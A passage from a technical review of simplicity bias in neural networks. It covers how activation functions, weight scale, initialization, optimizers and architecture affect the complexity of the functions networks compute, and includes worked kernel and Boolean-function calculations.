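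**Tanh, Gaussian and sine.** Nothing limits the rise for these three functions. In a sine network with two inputs and hidden layers of 256 units, no first-layer weight exceeds 0.15 at α = 1, so moving from one side of the square to the other changes the input to each sine by at most 0.3. The sine curve is nearly straight over that range. At α = 20, the change can reach 6.1, about one full cycle. The inputs to the second hidden layer are then typically about 12 in size, so its sines run through several cycles, and each further layer adds more oscillation. In a tanh network, large weights make each unit jump almost directly between −1 and 1, and layers of these steps cut the square into smaller and smaller patches. Yang and Salman's earlier results for S-shaped functions fit this pattern.

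The side-by-side plots exaggerate the contrast with ReLU because Teney and colleagues raised the multiplier to 50 for tanh, 30 for the Gaussian and 20 for sine, but only to 10 for ReLU and its relatives. Example images at the same multiplier of 6 give a fairer comparison, and the ReLU network still stays simple in them while the tanh network doesn't.

**Width.** Adding units changes what a network can represent after training, but not which functions random weights tend to produce. Teney and colleagues say that the contributions of the units in a layer average out. This result depends on the formula for s, which shrinks the weights as layers get wider and so keeps the spread of each sum about the same. If the weights stayed the same size, wider layers would produce larger sums, and a tanh or sine network should become more complex.

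**Layer normalization.** This operation, standard in transformers, subtracts the mean of a layer's sums and divides by their standard deviation:

x ← φ((x − mean(x)) / std(x)),

where φ is the activation function and x on the right is the list of sums. Doubling the weights doubles the standard deviation as well, so apart from the offsets the change cancels. Teney and colleagues list layer normalization among the components that lower complexity, but what they describe is a loss of sensitivity to weight size. For tanh, that means lower complexity when the weights are large. Many networks multiply the normalized sums by a learned scale, and this one number can then move the preferred complexity up or down.

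**Residual connections** add a layer's input to its output, giving x + φ(x). They brought complexity close to the minimum for all activation functions at all depths. Teney and colleagues explain that the signal can bypass the stack of nonlinear functions. A further reason applies to tanh, the Gaussian and sine, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, x comes to dominate the sum and the network becomes closer to linear.

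**Multiplicative gating.** A gated layer multiplies each unit's output by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the same inputs with separate weights. Attention layers also multiply internal signals. Teney and colleagues note that their result agrees with earlier work in which multiplication helped networks learn high frequencies. The product of two waves with a and b cycles contains a wave with a + b cycles, so each gated layer can double the highest frequency, and six layers can multiply it by 64.

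These results come from simulations of small networks with two inputs, and the low dimension may matter a great deal. Neighbouring points on the grid are about 0.03 apart, while flipping a bit written as −1 or 1 moves the input by 2. A function can therefore look smooth on the grid and still change its output with most bit flips. The weights were also larger than usual at initialization. Teney and colleagues point out in defence that large internal signals do occur in trained networks and would have the same effect. They add that normal and long-tailed weight distributions gave similar results, but the appendix they cite for this covers only trained networks.

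### A theory for very wide networks

*Spectral Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of these patterns, which *Neural Redshift* does not. The account covers untrained networks of unlimited width, with inputs on a sphere and weights scaled so that the signal has the same variance in every layer.

In such a network, the conjugate kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. If u is the cosine of that angle, one layer turns it into κ(u), the next turns that into κ(κ(u)), and so on. What matters is the slope of κ at u = 1, which measures how fast two nearly identical inputs drift apart. Without offsets, it equals

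κ′(1) = E[φ′(Z)²] / E[φ(Z)²],

where Z is a standard normal random number. After L layers the slope is κ′(1) multiplied by itself L times. The same number is an average over the network's frequencies ℓ, weighted by how much of the variance each one carries: the average of ℓ(ℓ + d − 1)/d, where d is the dimension of the sphere. This is roughly an average of squared frequency.

For ReLU, both expectations are 1/2, so the slope is 1 and this average is the same at every depth. Teney and colleagues saw this insensitivity to depth in their simulations. Di Lillo and colleagues also found numerically that at least 99% of a ReLU network's variance is concentrated in fewer than a handful of frequencies, however deep the network. The rest appears as isolated spikes, so a deep untrained ReLU network computes a nearly constant function with a few sharp features.

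For tanh, the slope is above 1, so the average grows exponentially with depth. For sine, the formula gives a slope of about 1.3, which compounds to a factor of about 5 over six layers. Doubling the input to each sine raises the slope to 4, and the factor over six layers to about 4,100. This compounding is why depth and weight size have such a strong effect together.

In theory, a GELU network becomes simpler than a ReLU network as depth increases, because GELU's slope is below 1. In simulations, however, Teney and colleagues found that GELU's complexity rises slightly with depth. The theory and the simulations differ in the size of the weights and the use of offsets, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

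*Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the boundary between inputs with outputs above a threshold and inputs with outputs below it. For activation functions such as ReLU and tanh, the expected size of this boundary shrinks to zero, stays constant or grows exponentially with depth, depending again on a single number. For a step function, the boundary is a fractal whose dimension rises with depth. Tanh approaches a step function as its weights grow, so large weights push a tanh network towards this fractal case.

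### A network with no frequency bias

Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for low frequencies to show that networks need not have one. It has a single hidden layer of sine units, and the weights into each unit are fixed, so each unit produces a wave of fixed frequency. Training adjusts only the offsets, which shift the waves, and the output weights, which set their strengths.

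When the output weights are random, every frequency has the same strength on average and the waves are not aligned, so the outputs look like white noise. The size of the weights makes no difference, because larger weights only scale the whole image.

The same property ruins generalization. If the waves cover all frequencies and directions on the grid and their shifts are random, the covariance between the outputs at grid points x and y is proportional to

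Σ_k cos(2π k · (x − y) / 64).

Every cosine is 1 when x and y are the same point, but the cosines cancel when the points differ, even if they are adjacent, so the right answer at one point gives no information about its neighbours. In a network dominated by low frequencies, however, the cosines for nearby points are all close to 1, so each training example constrains the outputs around it.

Teney and colleagues trained the network on 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph. It matched those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random. They also revisited an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, in which networks with randomly drawn weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on new data. With this architecture, such networks did not do well on new data, so gradient descent is not the cause of the failure.

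The network is a counterexample to the claim that all neural networks are simple by default. The exponential bound doesn't rule it out, even though a few lines of code can add up waves.

This counterexample is artificial, though, because its designers put the high frequencies in by hand. Among ordinary networks, the two views differ mostly on those with large weights. At α = 1, the small sine network above and a tanh network of that size are both close to linear, so the default view would be correct for both.

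### Untrained GPT-2

Teney and colleagues then looked for the same effects in GPT-2, where Goldblum and colleagues had found a preference for repetitive sequences. They drew random weights from the model's default distribution, gave the model one random token (a word or piece of a word), and had it generate 100 more by always choosing the token with the highest score. They averaged the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 such sequences.

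The standard model, with GELU and 12 blocks of layers, produced relatively simple sequences. Always taking the top-scoring token doesn't guarantee simplicity. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and if each token in a sequence were a random function of the one before, about 90% of such sequences would contain no repeated token.

Teney and colleagues found that replacing GELU with ReLU lowered the average complexity of the transformer's sequences, while using SELU, tanh or sine instead raised it. They also varied the scale in layer normalization from 0 to 7 (the default is 1), and larger scales generally produced more complex sequences. Increasing the number of blocks from 1 to 12 widened the differences between activation functions. They conclude that a transformer's preference for simple sequences comes from its components, with attention raising complexity and GELU, layer normalization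 and residual connections lowering it.

The GPT-2 results don't fully match those from the small networks. SELU resembled ReLU in the small networks, but in GPT-2 it raised complexity, as tanh and sine did. The curves for these three functions also have "shoulders", where the rise levels off before continuing. Teney and colleagues can't explain the shoulders, but suggest they may be related to how often the three functions output negative values.

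The Gaussian activation started low and climbed above most of the others at larger scales, which the theory for wide networks helps explain. For e^(−x²/2), the slope κ′(1) is 1/3, but it exceeds 1 when the input is multiplied by more than about 1.55. GPT-2 isn't a wide fully connected network, so the theory is only a rough guide here.

A more serious problem is that repetition may have a cause other than a preference for simple functions. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token. Residual connections carry the current token's vector through to the output, where it tends to match its own entry best, so an untrained model may repeat the current token for this reason alone. A different activation function could then change how much the model repeats by adding more or less noise to that vector. None of the variations separates the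 two causes.

### Activation functions learned from data

If activation functions control how complex a network's learned function tends to be, it should be possible to choose one to suit the task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by learning the activation function as a curve through about 50 points. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop then adjusts the curve to improve performance on held-out data. Each round starts from new random weights, so the curve can't depend on one favorable initialization.

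Searching for a better activation function did little to improve image classification. A search that started from ReLU ended at a curve much like GELU, and one that started from a flat line ended at a wavelet, a short burst of oscillation, which did about as well. When the networks had to predict the digit in an MNIST image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned activation functions were more irregular, the trained networks computed more complex functions, and accuracy was clearly higher than with ReLU.

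Neural networks often do worse than decision trees on tabular data, but learned activation functions closed the gap on 16 tabular datasets. On 22 algorithmic tasks, including arithmetic, networks with a single activation function learned from all the tasks together averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. For modular addition, the learned activation functions looked like sine waves.

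These results support the idea that ReLU's simplicity suits some tasks better than others. They are weaker evidence that complexity causes the differences in performance, because the search optimized performance and the researchers measured complexity afterwards. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, networks with ReLU and with learned activation functions differed in accuracy at the same level of complexity.

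## The view that training from small weights makes networks simple

In the two views above, simplicity comes from the functions that random weights compute, while in a third view it comes from how gradient descent then changes those weights. If the weights start near zero, the network has almost no features at first and must learn the ones it needs to fit the data, so it tends to stop at a simple function. A network with large initial weights already contains many random features and can fit the data by combining them.

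ReLU networks help to distinguish this view from the others. If they have no bias terms, their prior over Boolean functions doesn't depend on the initialization scale. So if the scale still changes what such a network computes after training, the prior can't explain the change.

### Lazy and rich training

Suppose one path through a network multiplies by a weight w twice, so it contributes w² to the output, and fitting the data requires raising this contribution by 1. If w starts at 100, it only has to move to about 100.005, but if it starts at 0.01, it has to grow about a hundredfold, to about 1.

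Training from w = 100 is lazy, meaning that the weights move so little relative to their size that the network's internal features stay the same. Training then amounts to fitting a linear model on fixed random features, which the neural tangent kernel describes completely. Training from w = 0.01 is rich, meaning that the features adapt substantially to the data.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly what each regime learns in a very small model, the diagonal linear network. It computes

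f(x) = b₁x₁ + … + b_d x_d, with b_i = u_i² − v_i².

Every u and v starts at the same value α, so all the coefficients b start at zero whatever the scale. The model can compute the same functions as ordinary linear regression, but it reaches them by a different route. Woodworth and colleagues proved that if gradient descent with infinitely small steps fits the data exactly, it ends at the solution with the smallest value of

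Q(b) = α² Σ q(b_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| ln |z|, so as α shrinks, the solution approaches the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is usually sparse, with many coefficients equal to zero.

### One equation with two answers

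Take a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and target 2. The coefficients must satisfy

b₁ + 2b₂ = 2,

which has infinitely many solutions. The one with the least sum of squares is (0.4, 0.8), and the one with the least sum of absolute values is (0, 1). The proof also gives the answer at any scale in between: b₁ = 2α² sinh(ν) and b₂ = 2α² sinh(2ν), where ν is the number that makes the equation hold.

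| Starting weight α | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

This happens because each weight grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to its input, so the weight on the second input compounds at twice the rate of the weight on the first. If the weights start at 0.01, the second has grown a hundredfold by the time the model fits the example, and the first only tenfold. If they start at 10, training ends long before compounding matters. The coefficients then change in proportion to the inputs, in a ratio of 1 to 2, which gives 0.4 and 0.8.

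A small α favors b₂ less strongly when the inputs are similar. If they were 1 and 1.1, b₁ would shrink only like α^0.18, and α would have to be around 10⁻¹¹ before b₁ fell to 1% of b₂. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a moderately large α is enough to get very close to the least-squares solution, but that some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the sparse solution. With three or more layers, α doesn't need to be nearly as small to get close to the sparse solution.

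Sparsity is only one measure of simplicity. If the inputs are bits written as −1 and 1, and the answer is the sign of the output, the weights (0.4, 0.8) and (0, 1) both copy the second bit. They therefore have the same entropy, degree and average sensitivity, although only the second is sparse.

When few inputs are relevant, a sparse solution needs far fewer examples to generalize well than the least-squares solution does. If r out of d inputs affect the target, the sparse solution needs roughly r·ln d examples, while the least-squares solution needs roughly d. If five of 1,000 inputs matter, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, up to constant factors.

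The effect was much smaller when Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST. Test error was about 1.4% when they multiplied a standard initialization by up to 2, and about 2.4% when they multiplied it by 50 or more. Every network fitted all its training labels. A supporter of the default view could fairly call this difference of one percentage point a refinement. The standard initialization was also just outside the lazy regime, far from the limit of tiny weights that the theory describes.

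They also fitted ReLU networks to a few data points with one-dimensional inputs. Networks trained from small weights joined the points with straight segments. Networks trained from large weights produced smooth curves resembling cubic splines, whose exact shape depended on the relative sizes of the weights in the two layers. The straight segments are simpler if simplicity means few bends, but the smooth curves may well be simpler on a Fourier measure, because sharp corners contain high frequencies.

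### A network that ends up linear

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* that a network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, trained from small enough weights, converges to the linear classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Leaky ReLU is a nonlinear activation function that multiplies negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero, so the network is also able to draw a boundary with many bends.

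The theorem places strong conditions on the data:

- A flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes.
- Whenever the training set contains an input x, it also contains −x with the opposite label.
- No training input is exactly at right angles to μ, the average of label times input.

The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps, unlimited training time and a technical condition that rules out branching paths near the start. It gives no bound on how small the initial weights have to be.

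While the weights are tiny, the outputs are too, so the units don't yet affect one another's training. The symmetry of the data cancels the effect of the activation function's nonlinearity, and every unit turns towards either μ or −μ. The layer then behaves like two units pointing in opposite directions. If φ is the leaky ReLU, these combine into φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + c)z, which is linear. The pair then rotates to the direction with the widest margin. The argument fails if all m units turn the same way, which has probability 2^−(m−1), or about 0.2% for ten units.

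Lyu and colleagues call their result fragile because adding three well-chosen points to any linearly separable dataset can break the guarantee about margins. The network still converges to a linear boundary, but a bent boundary would have a wider margin. For simplicity bias, the more important restriction is that a linear classifier must be able to fit the data.

### From saddle to saddle

Researchers have often seen the loss of a network with small initial weights fall in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. A plateau occurs when the weights pass close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. The point where all the weights are zero is usually a saddle.

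*SGD Learning on Neural Networks* (2023), a study of functions that depend on a few of many inputs, linked this stepwise learning to the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that a network has to learn at once. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each term adds one new input, while the parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. According to the paper's main conjecture, training time grows roughly as d² for the sum and d³ for the parity, where d is the total number of inputs. With 100 inputs, the parity would take about 100 times as long to learn as the sum, although both functions have degree 3.

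Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) gave a more general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They treat a layer as a sum of units. A unit can be an ordinary hidden unit, a convolutional kernel (one set of shared weights) or an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel). They prove two facts that hold for all three kinds of unit.

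A wide network contains the stationary points of every narrower one. If the gradient is zero in a two-unit network, we can copy one unit and split its output weight between the original and the copy. The three-unit network computes the same function, and its gradient is still zero. Identical units also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A layer with 100 units can therefore behave like a layer with one as long as its units are identical.

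Training from small weights can follow these paths from one saddle to the next, adding an effective unit each time. In linear networks, the data determine the order, because weights grow exponentially along each pattern in the data at a rate s that measures the pattern's strength. If the weights start at size ε, then by the time those along the strongest pattern reach about 1, those along a pattern half as strong have reached only √ε. The same rule holds in the worked equation, where the smaller weight ends at 0.1 when α = 0.01, and squaring it gives b₁ = 0.01.

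In simplified attention layers, the order of learning comes from the random initialization instead. Larger heads grow faster, so a head that starts slightly larger outgrows the others and learns first. Zhang and colleagues use partly heuristic arguments for the full sequence of steps, and they analyse it in detail only for two-layer linear and quadratic models. Their simulations also show it in ReLU, convolutional and deeper networks. Large initial weights, or equally strong patterns in the data, can remove the plateaus.

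*Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) studies how deep ReLU networks escape the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, the strongest component of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This bound is only 2 at layer 16, so the proven bias toward a single component is mild at ordinary depths.

In this theory, a function is "simple" if a few units can express it, even if it is highly sensitive. For example, a single unit that squares its sum can compute (x₁ + x₂)². For bits written as −1 and 1, this equals 2 + 2x₁x₂, which is the parity of the two bits apart from a constant and a scale factor. Parity is as sensitive as a function can be, yet this network learns it with one unit. The theory is therefore compatible with the view that components matter, because the activation function determines what one unit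 can do, while small weights limit how many units the network uses. The theory mainly concerns the order in which a network learns. The final function is simple only if a few units are enough to fit the data.

### Transformers that apply a rule or copy an answer

The choice between functions that fit the training data is clearest when the data leave a specific question open. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, built such a case from arithmetic. The symbols 1, 2, 3 and 4 stand for adding 5, adding 1, subtracting 2 and subtracting 8. The input contains a number followed by two symbols, among irrelevant numbers, and the model has to apply both operations to that number.

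Of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols, 14 appeared in training with correct answers. The pair (3, 4) appeared with a false answer, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and (4, 3) didn't appear. For (4, 3), a model that had learned the four operations separately would answer x − 10, while one that had learned to ignore the order of the symbols would give the same false answer as for (3, 4), x − 6.

The researchers set the standard deviation of the initial weights in a layer with d inputs to d^−γ and varied γ. For 256 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the standard deviation from 1/16 to 1/256. Transformers with small initial weights tended to answer x − 10, and those with larger ones x − 6. With still larger weights, deeper models failed even on pairs they had seen. GPT-2 showed the same trend.

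They argue that a model starting from small weights has to enlarge them to gain capacity, so it fits the data in the way that requires the least growth. Learning the operations requires four rules plus the exception for (3, 4), whereas ignoring order requires ten rules, one for each unordered pair.

They call these solutions reasoning and memorizing, but the second name is somewhat misleading because that solution also follows a rule the data supports. Additions and subtractions give the same result in either order, so every pair of symbols seen in both orders is evidence that order doesn't matter. For every setting, the researchers trained with nine learning rates, kept the highest accuracy for each solution's answer separately, and then averaged over three random seeds, so the result shows each solution at its best.

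These models used Adam with weight decay, a combination that Das and colleagues found largely removed the effect of initialization scale on image classification. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Two models can be equally accurate on new images from the same source but disagree about a kind of input that neither has seen.

### A simple feature that crowds out the rest

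Other experiments found a strong preference for simple features without unusually small weights. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave networks several features that could each predict the label perfectly. One was linear, with positive examples on one side and negative ones on the other. The rest were "slabs", in which the classes alternate along a line, for example in five bands. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces its decision boundary needs, which is one for the linear feature and four for a feature with five bands.

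The experiments tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values across examples and leaving the others intact. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slabs had essentially no effect, even on the network's raw scores. The preference for the simpler feature appeared across architectures and optimizers, and also in images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where the networks relied on the digit alone.

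The networks continued to rely on the linear feature even when this lowered their accuracy. In one dataset, the linear feature was uninformative for 10% of examples, so a linear classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy, while a classifier using the slabs could still reach 100%.

A small calculation shows how training from small weights would produce this preference. Suppose the linear feature equals the label, −1 or 1, and a three-band slab feature is 0 for negative examples and equally likely to be −1 or 1 for positive ones. In the early phase that Lyu and colleagues analysed, a ReLU unit pointing along a feature grows exponentially at a rate of half the average of label × ReLU(feature). The rate is 1/4 for the linear feature and 1/8 for the slab. If both units start at 0.001, the slab unit has reached only about 0.03 when the linear unit reaches 1.

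Larger initial weights, however, would probably not make the network use the slabs. Shah and colleagues used 50 input dimensions and rotated the data at random, so no single dimension revealed a feature. A lazy network would have to build the alternating bands out of fixed random features, which generally takes far more examples than building a linear function. Lazy and rich training should therefore both favour the linear feature. Initialization scale can change which solution a network learns only if the two regimes favour different solutions, as they do in the arithmetic task.

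The amount of training data also affects how complex a rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) compares a network with a program that compresses the training labels as far as possible. The program must store a rule and the labels that the rule gets wrong. A more complex rule takes more space, so the program should use it only if it saves even more space on the labels, which is more likely with a larger dataset. As the training set grew, networks tested on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as the best possible compressor.

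Under this account, no amount of data would make a network switch from a perfect linear feature to the slabs, because there are no errors to correct. When the linear feature fails on 10% of examples, switching saves about 0.1 bits per example, so a large enough dataset should make the network switch.

### An optimizer that learns everything at once

If networks become simple because they learn one thing at a time, an optimizer that makes them learn everything together should weaken the bias toward simplicity. Muon, a recent optimizer popular for training language models, appears to weaken it. Ordinary gradient descent changes a weight matrix most along the strongest patterns in the gradient. Muon rescales the update so that all the patterns have equal strength.

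In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analyse a simplified version of Muon, without momentum, in linear networks. From small weights, gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, slowing down near a saddle point before each one. Simplified Muon increases the weights for all patterns at the same speed. A pattern of strength s needs two weights that multiply to s, so each weight has to reach √s, and simplified Muon finishes learning the weaker patterns first. They also find that in simplified attention, gradient descent learns the heads one by one, while simplified Muon learns them together.

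Their clearest test of the consequences uses a linear network in which a shared hidden layer connects seven input sources to seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the task is the same for every source. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-destination combinations, and both optimizers fitted these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers for the other combinations, and its hidden layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task requires. The network trained with simplified Muon used many more dimensions and failed on most of the unseen combinations.

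Learning one pattern at a time isn't always an advantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits with an extra pixel whose position indicated the label. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD relied mostly on the digit's shape and did better than those trained with the full version of Muon on images without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, the SGD networks learned the pixel first and did worse than the Muon networks.

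The models are small, the tasks are artificial, and the proofs don't cover Muon as people use it. But in the seven-source experiment, training the same architecture on the same data produced two different functions, so the architecture alone doesn't determine how simple the trained function is. This result also counts against the strongest form of the default view, that almost any method that fits the data should find much the same simple function.

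## Whether activation function and weight variance can remove the bias

The sampling experiment behind the default view used only ReLU networks. Yang and Salman (2019) repeated it with both ReLU and erf networks in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*. For each setting, they drew 10,000 random networks with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 units, and recorded the function each one computed.

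With ReLU, a single function made up more than 10% of the sample. With erf, repeats became rarer as the weights grew, and at a weight variance of 4 no function appeared twice. The weight variance is σ_w², where each weight into a unit with N inputs has variance σ_w²/N. Xavier initialization gives σ_w² = 1 when neighbouring layers have the same width, so weights with a variance of 4 are typically only twice as large as under Xavier.

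A sample without repeats is weaker evidence of a uniform prior than it looks. Ten thousand functions form about 50 million pairs, so finding no repeats only shows that the probability of two random networks computing the same function is below roughly one in ten million. Under a uniform prior, that probability would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Yang and Salman base most of their case on a calculation instead of sampling.

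### The conjugate kernel

Each unit in a very wide network sums many small random contributions, so over random draws of the weights, its sums for any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero. The covariances completely determine this distribution. The conjugate kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the network's outputs on inputs x and x′.

The kernel follows from a calculation that goes layer by layer. For n input bits written as −1 and 1, the sums in the first layer have covariance

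Σ₁(x, x′) = σ_w² · (x · x′)/n + σ_b²,

where σ_b² is the variance of the offsets. Each later layer has

Σ_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_w² · E[φ(a)φ(b)] + σ_b²,

where φ is the activation function and a and b are normal variables whose variances and covariance come from Σ_l. The last Σ is the conjugate kernel.

All inputs of −1s and 1s have the same length, so K depends only on how many bits two inputs share. We can write it as K(x, y) = Φ((x · y)/n). This symmetry is enough to find the kernel's eigenfunctions, the functions that averaging against the kernel only rescales. Let x^S be the product of the bits in a set S, and write y as x multiplied bit by bit by a third input z. Then

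E_y[K(x, y) · y^S] = x^S · E_z[Φ((z₁ + … + z_n)/n) · z^S].

The last factor doesn't depend on x, so x^S is an eigenfunction and the factor is its eigenvalue. Relabelling the bits leaves the factor unchanged, so it depends only on k, the number of bits in S. Every term of degree k therefore has the same eigenvalue, μ_k.

A wide untrained network computes a random polynomial in which each term of degree k has a coefficient with mean 0 and variance μ_k. There are C(n, k) such terms, so the share of the output's variance at degree k is

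C(n, k) · μ_k / Σ_j C(n, j) · μ_j.

The table gives these shares for two hidden layers and seven bits, before the threshold turns the output into a bit.

| Network | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, σ_w² = σ_b² = 2 | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| ReLU, no offsets | 51% | 31% | 13% | 4% |
| Erf, σ_w² = 4, no offsets | 0% | 77% | 0% | 23% |
| Uniformly random function | 1% | 5% | 16% | 77% |

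The first row is the ReLU network that Yang and Salman sampled. It is usually close to constant, so the same few functions recur. Much of this comes from its large offsets, since the degree-0 share falls to 51% without them. That may be why their most common function was about ten times as frequent as the 1.1% Zipf's law predicts.

At two hidden layers, a weight variance of 4 stops the erf network's functions from repeating, but the network still strongly prefers low degree. The functions don't repeat because the variance at degree 1 is spread over seven independent coefficients, and the higher-degree terms alter the result in many different ways.

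### One flipped bit, layer by layer

The effect of depth is easiest to follow for two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit. Six bits agree and one disagrees, so the inputs' correlation is (6 − 1)/7 = 5/7, or about 0.714. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) gives closed-form expressions for E[φ(a)φ(b)] with both activation functions.

For ReLU without offsets, one layer turns a correlation u into

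κ(u) = [√(1 − u²) + (π − arccos u) · u] / π.

At u = 5/7 the square root is 0.700 and arccos u is 0.775. The result is (0.700 + 2.366 × 0.714)/π = 0.761. The weight variance doesn't appear in the formula, because it multiplies the variances and the covariance by the same factor.

For erf, with variance v and covariance c before the activation function,

E[φ(a)φ(b)] = (2/π) · arcsin(2c / (1 + 2v)).

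With σ_w² = 4 and no offsets, the first layer has v = 4 and c = 4 × 5/7 = 2.857. After the activation function, the variance is (2/π) · arcsin(8/9) = 0.697 and the covariance is (2/π) · arcsin(5.714/9) = 0.438, so the correlation falls to 0.438/0.697 = 0.628. For the next layer, multiplying the variance and covariance by 4 and applying the formula again gives a variance of 0.644 and a covariance of 0.358, so the correlation falls to 0.555.

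| Hidden layers | ReLU, no offsets | Erf, σ_w² = 4, no offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.824 | 0.487 |
| 4 | 0.847 | 0.424 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

The ReLU correlation creeps towards 1 ever more slowly, while the erf correlation ends up shrinking by about 15% per layer.

These correlations determine average sensitivity, because two outputs with correlation u differ in sign with probability arccos(u)/π. After two hidden layers, flipping one input bit changes the answer 21% of the time for ReLU and 31% of the time for erf. With seven input bits, the average sensitivities are 1.4 and 2.2, compared with 3.5 for a function drawn uniformly at random.

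### White noise, and the bias that remains

At 32 layers, the erf network's outputs on two inputs that differ in one bit have the same sign about 50.1% of the time, barely above chance. The outputs are even less related when the inputs differ in more bits, unless they differ in all seven. Because erf(−z) = −erf(z) and the network has no offsets, flipping all seven bits always reverses the output. The network therefore always computes an odd function. The 128 inputs form 64 opposite pairs, and which input in a pair gets the positive output is close to an independent coin flip, so each of the 2⁶⁴ odd functions is about equally likely.

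Yang and Salman reached the same conclusion from the eigenvalues, which are zero for even degrees and all equal for odd degrees. They describe this as white noise on the space of odd functions. As measured by degree and average sensitivity, this network has no simplicity bias beyond the requirement that its functions be odd.

Yang and Salman also proved that no choice of activation function, depth or variance can take this further and reverse the bias. For every fully connected network on the Boolean cube,

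μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

A random walk gives some intuition for why. Any such kernel is a sum of powers of the correlation with nonnegative coefficients. For the power m, the eigenvalue of x^S is the probability that a random walk ends with exactly the set S selected. The walk starts with no bits selected, then m times picks a bit at random and switches whether it is selected. If two sets both have an even number of bits, or both have an odd number, the walk is never more likely to end at the larger set than at the smaller one.

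The theorem permits equality, as in the 32-layer network. It also compares only single terms, so high degrees can still hold most of the variance because they contain more terms. For example, a uniformly random odd function on seven bits has 55% of its variance at degree 3 and 11% at degree 1.

### Ordered and chaotic regimes

Physicists' theory of random networks puts the boundary between these two behaviours at a particular weight variance. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits the layer-by-layer variance formula to Poole and colleagues (2016), and gives the criterion in terms of a growth factor χ. For an activation function φ whose input variance has settled at q,

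χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q · Z)²],

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is the slope κ′(1) from the theory of very wide networks, now for any weight variance and with offsets allowed. Each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ. In the ordered regime χ is below 1 and nearby inputs converge. In the chaotic regime it is above 1 and they separate. The boundary, χ = 1, is the edge of chaos.

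Without offsets, erf reaches the edge at σ_w² = π/4, or about 0.79, and tanh reaches it at σ_w² = 1. For erf with σ_w² = 4, also without offsets, q settles at about 2.51 and χ is about 1.53. ReLU doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Its χ is σ_w²/2, which exceeds 1 when σ_w² is above 2, but the signal's variance grows by the same factor, so the correlation between two inputs still rises.

Louis's group accepted Yang and Salman's result and used it as a tool. A weakness of the earlier work, as Mingard and colleagues wrote in 2025, was that nobody could turn the simplicity bias down to see whether generalization suffered. With tanh they could. They sampled networks with seven input bits and ten hidden layers of 40 units, drawing 100 million sets of weights at values of σ_w from 1 to 8. (These are standard deviations, so σ_w = 8 is a weight variance of 64.)

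At σ_w = 1, the prior closely resembled that of a ReLU network. It became less biased as σ_w rose, while the ReLU prior barely changed. Even at σ_w = 8, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Each of them still has a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too low for it to appear in a sample of 10,000 or even 100 million, so the kind of sampling Yang and Salman did would not detect a bias of this size.

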